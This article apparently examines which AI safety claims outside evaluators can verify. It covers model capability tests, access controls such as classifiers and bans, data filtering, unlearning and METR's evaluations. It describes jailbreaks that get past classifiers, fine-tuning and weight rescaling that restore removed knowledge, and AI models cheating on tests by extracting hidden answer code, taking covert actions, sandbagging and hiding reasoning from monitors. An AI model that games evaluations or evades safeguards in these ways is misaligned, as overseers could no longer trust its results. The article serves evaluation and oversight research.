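# Which AI safety claims outsiders can check: model capability versus access controls

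## The two kinds of claim, and what it means to check one

AI developers defend the release of a powerful model with two kinds of claim. A capability claim is about what a model can or cannot do when someone tries hard to make it, for example that it cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent. An operational claim is about how well the developer's access controls and staff perform in daily use, for example that a filter stops such requests and that the company closes the accounts that send them. Access controls are all the measures outside the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) that determine who gets which answer, including automatic filters, identity checks, monitoring and bans.

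The difference matters most to outsiders, meaning evaluators, auditors and regulators who do not work for the developer. An outsider with access to a model can ask it questions and grade the answers, but needs the company's records to find out whether the company banned the right people last month.

A single release often rests on both kinds of claim. In September 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. In its *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model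 could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. For novel weapons, then, Anthropic had an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model is safe because it could not cause the harm even if misused. It had no such argument for known weapons, so it relied on filters and vetting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced successors in November with the same arrangement.

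### The path of a dangerous request

Suppose someone asks a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's servers, how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. The person's account determines which model receives the question. A member of the public gets Fable, but a biomedical laboratory that has passed Anthropic's verification programme may get Mythos and an answer that Fable would withhold.

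On Fable 5, the request next goes to an input classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text as acceptable or unacceptable. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, the service can refuse it, or pass it to a weaker model and notify the user. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the weaker model is Opus 5, chosen because it is less able to help a malicious user with biology.

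If the input classifier misses the request, the model may still refuse, since developers train models to turn down harmful questions. But the model still has the knowledge, and clever wording, known as a jailbreak, can get it to answer. An output classifier then checks the answer and can block it.

The remaining steps are slower, and people carry out some of them. The service logs the exchange, and monitoring software searches the log for suspicious patterns, perhaps across many conversations that each look harmless. An employee reads what the software flags and decides whether to warn the user, suspend the account or ban it. The user can appeal, or open another account under a different name.

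Capability removal means making a model lack hazardous knowledge, either by filtering its training data or by later unlearning (further training that aims to erase the knowledge). If the removal worked, the model answers the same request with generalities or mistakes, whether the request comes from the laboratory, an anonymous user or a thief who has copied the weights, and no classifier or reviewer has to intervene. Whether removal works that well is a separate and hard question. But a claim about removal concerns a single model that stays the same until the developer retrains it, while a claim about Fable's protection concerns software and staff that the developer can change at any time.

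### Who the outsiders are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology and cyberattack, and tests the safeguards around them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its American counterpart. Audit firms examine a company's practices as well as its models, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture among the evaluators the company now works with. Regulators, such as the European AI Office, have legal powers that the others lack.

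None of them certifies systems as safe. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the science as too young for that, and presents an outside evaluation as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that there is also no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

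### Five conditions for a check

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. What puts an outsider in a position to confirm anything? Five conditions cover most of it:

1. The outsider can reach the thing that the claim is about.
2. The outsider can repeat the test.
3. The outsider knows that it is the right system.
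4. The outsider has evidence that the developer did not select.
5. The outsider can tell whether the result still holds later.

Outsiders can struggle to get the access they need to check a claim, even when the claim is about a model. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users. A tester with that access faces the classifiers and refusals, so when a model fails a biology test, the result may reflect the safeguards and not the model's capability. To measure the model, the tester needs an unguarded version, a copy that the developer supplies for testing without classifiers and with weaker refusals or none. Anthropic supplies something close to this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. To check an operational claim, an outsider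 needs access to a review queue, a set of past decisions or a team. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors primarily need access to people.

A typical capability test is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and anyone with the tasks, the model and the settings could run it again. A model's answers vary somewhat from run to run, so the comparison is between averages. METR (2026), for example, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, through an API, the connection that a customer's program uses to send requests to a model. One task was a restricted form of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. By contrast, an outsider cannot rerun a reviewer's past decision to leave an account open, but can trace it in the records or give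 the reviewer a similar case.

Checking a claim about a system requires establishing that the system tested is the one in service. A test of Mythos does not measure Fable's classifiers, although the two share their weights. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, from a snapshot of the model, and Anthropic announced the release on November 9, so somebody has to connect the snapshot with the release. Even the right weights may behave differently in a test than in service. Krywko reported that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that frontier models adapt to the person they appear to be talking to, giving more cautious answers to employees of AI laboratories, though the effects were small on average.

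The condition about selection is needed because a developer can mislead without writing a false sentence, by choosing which weeks of logs to hand over. This risk is small for an evaluator who writes the questions and runs them all, but often larger for someone who studies safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy under which outsiders stress-test safeguards if the developer decides that a deployment warrants it. Companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through.

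Results also go out of date. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% because the classifiers were stopping too much harmless work. That may well have been the right decision, but it made any outsider's measurements of the old settings obsolete. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when one of them fails.

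### Checking, disclosure and assertion

Disclosure means that the developer publishes information, while checking means that somebody else establishes whether it is true. Anthropic reported on its Transparency Hub 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. A reader can work out that about 11% of appeals succeeded but cannot recount the bans.

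Evaluators can also check a claim without much of the evidence becoming public. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a good deal of internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Everyone else therefore has to trust METR's judgment of that evidence.

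Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks this isn't enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own view, not least so that they can tell good evaluators from friendly ones. Cotra also makes a more basic complaint, that what companies now publish about the risk of losing control of AI is too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Claims about misuse can have the same problem, and outsiders can't check a claim that vague however much access they have.

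A developer assertion is a statement by the developer that the outsider accepts without underlying evidence. Outside work includes more of these assertions than readers may suppose. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and they describe the lowest as the peak of current practice. At that level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect a gap between its documents and what its staff do. A true assertion can also leave out what an outsider most wants to know. For example, the Associated Press (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it had blocked each malicious activity it identified, but the statement does not cover activities the company failed to identify.

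In October 2026, Anthropic began giving an outside team from METR access like an employee's, which could let the team check some claims that were previously only assertions.

### Whether a control would work, and whether it did

Auditors separately assess whether a control, as specified, would work if people followed it (design effectiveness) and whether it did work throughout a stated period (operating effectiveness).

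For example, a rule might require staff to review every flagged account within 24 hours. Even if staff follow it perfectly, the rule can fail because it is badly designed. An outsider can judge the design from the written rule and a few interviews, by asking whether flags reach someone with the power to ban, whether anyone is on duty on Sunday, and whether 24 hours is short enough if a user can get everything useful in the first ten minutes.

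To judge the operation, the outsider needs the flags themselves, say all those from January to June, with a record of when each one arose and when somebody reviewed it. If staff reviewed 970 of 1,000 flags within the day, the average delay could look excellent even though the other 30 all waited through the same holiday weekend. The outsider also has to know that the list is complete, because a flag that never entered the system cannot show up as late.

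*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) draws on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) to describe a real case of that last worry, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models, a flag meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An auditor could have read the classifiers' specification during that period and found nothing wrong with it, and sampling the review records would not have revealed the gap either, because the traffic never reached any review. Finding the gap required checking the raw transcripts or the setting itself, and the public knows about it because Anthropic disclosed it.

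### Five claims, graded

Claims that can sound equally firm in a press release get very different results on the five conditions. The table shows the results for an outsider who has an unguarded version of the model but no special access to the company's records.

| Claim | Can reach it | Can repeat the test | Knows it is the right system | Has evidence the developer did not select | Can tell if it still holds |
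|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model fails this virology test" | Yes | Yes | Mostly on the developer's word | Yes | Yes, for that version with the same tools |
| "No one can make it pass" | Yes | Each attempt, but not all possible attempts | Mostly on the developer's word | Yes | No; a new technique can overturn it |
| "The classifier catches 95% of harmful requests" | With test prompts, not on real traffic | With test prompts | Only for the settings on that day | Only the test prompts | No |
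| "We ban repeat offenders" | Hardly | Only with test accounts | Unclear | No | No |
| "We fixed the breach within a day" | Only the present state of the fix | No | Only for the present state | No | The date will not change; the fix may come undone |

The virology result is the easiest to check. The test has fixed questions and a score, so an outsider who doubts the developer's figure can run it and get their own. But the developer supplied the copy of the model, so the outsider can't be sure it is the model the claim is about.

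"No one can make it pass" is also a capability claim, but it is much harder to check. Although one success refutes it, no number of failures can prove it, because the next tester may put more effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its own methods have a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much as a well-motivated actor might.

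The 95% figure is a statement about recall, the share of truly harmful requests that a classifier catches:

recall = harmful requests caught ÷ (harmful requests caught + harmful requests missed)

An outsider can write 200 harmful prompts, send them in and count how many the classifier blocks, which gives its recall on those prompts. But the developer's claim is about real users, and calculating recall for them requires the number of harmful requests that got past the classifier, which even the developer may not know. Published percentages often cover less than they appear to. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocks a particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks other techniques. A developer can also raise recall to 100% by blocking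 everything, so measuring the effect on harmless work requires the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a classifier wrongly flags.

The claim "We ban repeat offenders" first has Cotra's problem, because it is unclear what counts as a repeat and whether an offender is an account or a person. Even if the developer defines both terms, the people who matter most are those who came back under a new name without anyone noticing, and the ban records do not identify them as returning. Anthropic's page lists 11.4 million bans but gives no estimate of how many of the banned people returned.

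The claim about the breach concerns a single past event. An outsider with permission can try to exploit the same fault again and find it closed. That is useful, but it doesn't show when the company found the fault. A company that repairs a fault within a day of finding it can truthfully claim a one-day fix, even if the fault had been open for eleven months. Only internal messages, change records and the people involved can establish when anyone first knew about it.

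The grades suggest an asymmetry, which is still a thesis to be tested. An outsider with access to a model can check a capability claim largely through their own work, while an operational claim rests largely on records that the developer makes, keeps and selects. Two of the five examples fit this thesis badly. "No one can make it pass" is a capability claim that nobody can confirm, while the classifier claim is operational, yet an outsider can at least attack the classifier with their own prompts. The developer also decides who gets an unguarded version of the model. If testers depend heavily on that access, capability tests may rely on the company's goodwill almost as much as an audit of its records does. The thesis would also be weaker if auditors could draw their own samples from logs they knew to be complete.

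## What rerunning a capability test can show

To test whether a model could help with a dangerous task, testers usually give it a harmless stand-in instead of the task itself, such as finding the mistake in a safe laboratory procedure. The score depends heavily on how they set up the test. A good example is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download its weights, and OpenAI described its tests in some detail.

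### The parts of a test

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes a 108-question, open-ended version of ProtocolQA. Each question is based on a published laboratory protocol with a serious error introduced. The model reads a description of the failed result and has to say how to fix the procedure.

The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and collects its answers. Here it included a web browser, so OpenAI blocked sites where the model could have looked up the answers, and OpenAI also reviewed any sessions that a classifier flagged for cheating. Elicitation included further training to stop the model from refusing and to make it better at biology. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the short answers.

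For a human baseline, OpenAI gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience. The median expert scored 42%. OpenAI also compares models with a figure of 54%, which the model card calls the consensus expert baseline. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's longer paper on the same tests, describes 54% as the 80th-percentile expert's score. Anyone repeating the comparison would need to know which description is correct.

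Small choices in how a test is run can change its result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a virology test designed by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose a single correct option. When SecureBio tested the same models in a harder format that required finding every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had not shown.

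To repeat a test, a second party needs much more than the questions. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, says they need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics, and acknowledges that this is often hard to achieve. Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None of the three fully described its elicitation, gave an example question, or included a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong, so a reader with only the report could not have repeated the tests.

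Even the number format of the weights can change the result of a capability test. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, removed a programming skill from a model and then retrained the model to recover it. With their gentlest retraining, about 82% of the recovered performance disappeared when they evaluated the model in the 16-bit format typical of released models instead of the 32-bit format used in training. The gains from stronger retraining survived the conversion, so the 16-bit format is not a reliable defence. But two careful testers could disagree about a weak retraining attack just because they saved the weights in different formats.

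### Why success is easier to confirm than failure

A successful capability test produces evidence that outsiders can inspect. For example, if a model breaks into a test network, an outsider can run the same commands, and if they work, the model has the ability.

The outsider still has to rule out success for the wrong reason. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Checks like this take work, but the answers to be checked already exist.

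Failures are harder to interpret. Suppose a model fails all 60 of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The test can rule out a success rate above about 5% with 95% confidence. When every attempt fails, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 straight failures, and 0.1% takes 2,995.

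Whether a 5% success rate is reassuring depends on how much a failed attempt sets an attacker back. Someone with a 4.9% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

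The calculation also assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of what the tester cares about. Sixty attempts at one task give a bound for that task alone. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss on five simulated computer networks, and the model broke into none of them without hints. Repeating the runs on those networks would not make the sample of networks any larger. Even if the five were a random sample of the networks an attacker might face, which they were not, zero out of five would leave an upper bound of 45% on the share that the model could break into.

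Above all, the bound applies only to the elicitation method the tester used. On a set of long-form questions about making biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. A tester could have collected thousands of refusals and calculated a tiny upper bound on the model's success rate. After OpenAI gave the model further training that removed the refusals and made it better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline on the same questions.

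### The inability argument, premise by premise

Developers can set out their reasons for a release as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough to use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify the assumptions that such a case needs when it rests on capability tests. For misuse by people, the inability argument runs roughly as follows:

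1. The testers have considered every route to the harm that a malicious user could find.
2. On each route, a model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the dangerous task.
3. The testers drew out at least as much of the model's ability as a malicious user could.
4. The model failed the stand-in tasks.
5. Therefore, a malicious user could not cause the harm with the model's help.

Rerunning the test shows whether the model really failed the stand-in tasks, but the argument can still be unsound if any of its other premises is false.

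No experiment can show that the testers thought of every route an attacker might take. They have to know the field at least as well as the attackers do, and Barnett and Thiergart note that this is hard when the attacker may be a state.

The link between the stand-in and the real task is also a matter of judgment. It holds only if success at the real task requires success at the stand-in. The gpt-oss assessment depended heavily on ProtocolQA. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. If an attacker could hire a technician to fix a failed experiment, a model's weakness at fixing protocols would offer much less protection.

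Outsiders can test the premise about elicitation by trying harder than the developer did. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify this premise for misuse if testers get better access than attackers. For example, testers might be allowed to fine-tune an unguarded version of the model (train it further on chosen data), while the public can only send monitored requests. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the premise for harm an AI system causes by acting on its own, partly because the system might underperform on purpose.

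They propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and defend them before outside experts. Reviewers would then know which ones to challenge, though the assumptions would be no easier to prove.

### What outsiders could check about gpt-oss

Attackers can fine-tune a model with open weights, so testing the released version is not enough. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They then trained it on biology with a web browser, including protocols with errors that o3 had deliberately inserted, and trained a separate version on 264 hacking challenges.

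The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The hacking version improved very little. OpenAI concluded that even a determined attacker could not bring gpt-oss to the High level in either field. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better with more data, better tools, or further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

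METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session. METR also read transcripts of test runs, but these came from o4-mini, a different model that had been given similar training. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days.

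The review improved the study. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. For example, METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA and reported that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the problem and reran all the models.

METR could judge whether OpenAI had tested the model well, but not whether the scores supported OpenAI's verdict, because OpenAI did not share its thresholds. When METR asked what results would put a model in the "High" category, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry.

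SecureBio had more direct evidence, because it tested a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. It found that this version generally did worse than o3 but better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model that nobody had fine-tuned for the comparison.

Since the release, anyone has been able to try to beat OpenAI's result. But OpenAI kept the fine-tuned weights private, so a challenger has to redo the fine-tuning without OpenAI's internal data or software. A lower score would show little, because OpenAI may be better at training models, but a much higher score would show that OpenAI underestimated the model.

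### Training against a claim of removal

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous biosecurity text from its pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, and cutting several biology datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose data had not been cut in the same way, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Either the filter missed what mattered for these tests, or the model learned enough from what remained.

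*Deep Ignorance* is a more thorough attempt. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about such threats, with no observed loss in other subjects.

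The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training had withstood. One such attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

The filtering failed when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when also given the abstract. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing, did block these answers, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. The team points out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. But a model can still help by explaining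 and applying the passage, so evidence that it lacks some knowledge is not enough to show that it cannot help.

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, and in October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used them to challenge the result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They exploited the fact that two sets of weights in a language model, called queries and keys, affect the output only through their product. Multiplying the queries by 8 and dividing the keys by 8 therefore leaves every answer unchanged, but it changes how the model learns. Under plain gradient descent, the basic training method, the rescaling makes the effective steps 64 times smaller for the queries and 64 times larger for the keys.

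Fine-tuning on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates, with three runs per model, brought the filtered model to 58.5% accuracy on the training questions and the unfiltered model to 68.9%. After rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3%, about the same as the unfiltered one. Rescaling could also make the unfiltered model slower to learn than the original filtered model. It needed 225 updates to reach 60%, compared with 150 for the filtered model, even though it had seen all the text that the filter removed.

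This is good evidence that slow relearning does not prove the knowledge is missing, but weaker evidence against filtering itself. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, and three runs are too few to tell whether that gap is real. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no resistance, but elsewhere they limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget.

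Two other studies from 2026, which used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, suggest that the timing of removal matters a good deal. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual medical words and phrases, rather than whole documents, out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to match their largest filtered model at predicting medical text. Undoing the filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a topic.

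*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered documents and also trained the model against medical text at regular intervals during pretraining. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make the model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. The figure is not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because that paper measured correct answers to questions.

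Removing capabilities after training worked less well. Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, tested several methods on harmless facts and programming skills, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. None removed the target durably while sparing related skills. In eight runs with one method, RMU, the edited models became much worse at choosing the right ending for a geography statement. But when Proud and Fram compared how strongly the models answered "yes" to each candidate, the true answer came first every time. In another experiment, they removed the ability to write Perl programs without much damage to other skills, but all five edited models recovered at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples.

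Some tests cannot be checked publicly because their subject is too dangerous. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that attackers could reverse filtering with relatively few resources in the models it studied, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Because the finding could help an attacker, the team withheld the model weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. Other researchers can follow the published method but cannot rerun the attack on the same models.

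### When the developer holds the weights

Most of these attacks require the weights. An outsider cannot rescale or edit a model that runs on the developer's servers, and can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that service. With prompts alone, it is hard to tell a model that lacks knowledge from one that withholds it. Proud and Fram trained two models to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test, including one about the capital of Canada. The models still had the knowledge, and picked the true answer from a list of candidates about 91% of the time. But Proud and Fram found this by reading the probabilities that the models assigned to "yes" and "no", which a developer may not let an outsider see.

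Closed weights also make the inability argument easier to defend, because ordinary attackers cannot fine-tune the model. A tester who can further train a version without safeguards may well elicit more capability than any customer could. The tester loses that advantage if someone steals the weights.

An outsider may also be unable to retest a hosted model later, because the developer can update or retire it. Someone who thinks of a better attack next year may no longer have the original model to test it on. Rosati and colleagues could test the *Deep Ignorance* models more than a year after their release because the files had not changed and the researchers needed no one's permission. The Frontier Model Forum warns that, even while a hosted model is available, exact replication may be infeasible if it would expose trade secrets or depends on systems that the developer cannot safely share.

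## Where capability tests still depend on the developer

When a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, an outside evaluator tests whatever copy the developer supplies, for as long as the developer allows. METR usually works this way. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models' ability to act on their own, dated from March 2023 to September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family.

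### What a visiting evaluator takes on trust

The evaluator has to trust that the developer has handed over its strongest checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). According to METR's published log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and a newer one on November 7. On November 11 OpenAI told METR that the newer checkpoint was the final one. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR's results for the final model all date from after the warning, but METR relied on OpenAI to tell it about the bug and which checkpoint was final.

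The evaluator also has to trust that an unguarded version is unguarded. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For one test of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic used a "helpful-only variant with reduced safety training". An outsider cannot tell from either name how much of the safety training the developer removed. Counting refusals helps, but a model can give a vague or weakened answer without refusing, and that looks the same as inability.

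Removing safety training can change much more than how often a model refuses. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured how often models took covert actions across 24 simulated environments. The rate was 2.46% for GPT-5 and 28.36% for its helpful-only version, which lacks the safety training. An evaluator who uses a helpful-only version to test biology knowledge has to assume that such changes matter little for that test, which may be true.

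Another unknown is whether training taught the model to hide what it can do. Evaluators look for signs of hiding in reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. If the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the traces might look clean even if the model was hiding capabilities. An outsider who sees only the finished model does not know what the developer rewarded or penalised.

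Test results also depend on whether the evaluator had enough time and the right tools. METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 and two to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while customers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when its harness used compaction, which preserves important context during a long run. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

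### The assurance checklist

METR deals with these unknowns partly by asking the developer about them. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR introduced an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the model for OpenAI to answer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 sets METR's main assumptions beside summaries of the company's answers:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
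|---|---|
| Training had not pushed the model to hide information or otherwise make METR's results misleading | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities, and put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or sabotaging research | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume |
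| METR's results agreed with the evidence OpenAI's researchers had | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

METR also did a good deal of its own testing. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of software task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. An automated monitor also checked 789 runs for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found no clear evidence of it.

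METR tentatively concluded from both the tests and OpenAI's answers that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to mislead them strategically about its abilities, or to keep itself running outside human control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the checklist made METR more confident that the test and monitoring results were not misleading.

The answers were OpenAI's own assertions. METR used a similar list for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and assumed they were true. Several of the answers also cover only what OpenAI knew. An honest answer of "no known technique" can still turn out wrong if somebody later finds one. Still, a specific written answer is useful because an employee or a later investigation could contradict it.

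METR also pointed out that if it had found a serious risk in GPT-5, the best moment to act would have passed by the time it received access. The risks it was studying can arise from use inside the company or theft of the weights, both of which can happen before a release.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026 METR had fuller access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and the railfree version through an API, along with the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and updated answers to key parts of a questionnaire. METR still could not produce a time horizon it trusted.

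The trouble was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored such attempts:

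- Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

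The top of that last interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the standard method has a weakness, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The method also depends on METR catching the cheating.

Scoring mattered much less for earlier models than for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. Counting cheating as success would have raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the runs.

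METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depended partly on the developer's own test results.

OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to review and approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and says the review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

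Other agreements have been looser. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the public text. But METR wrote that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

### When the tests run out

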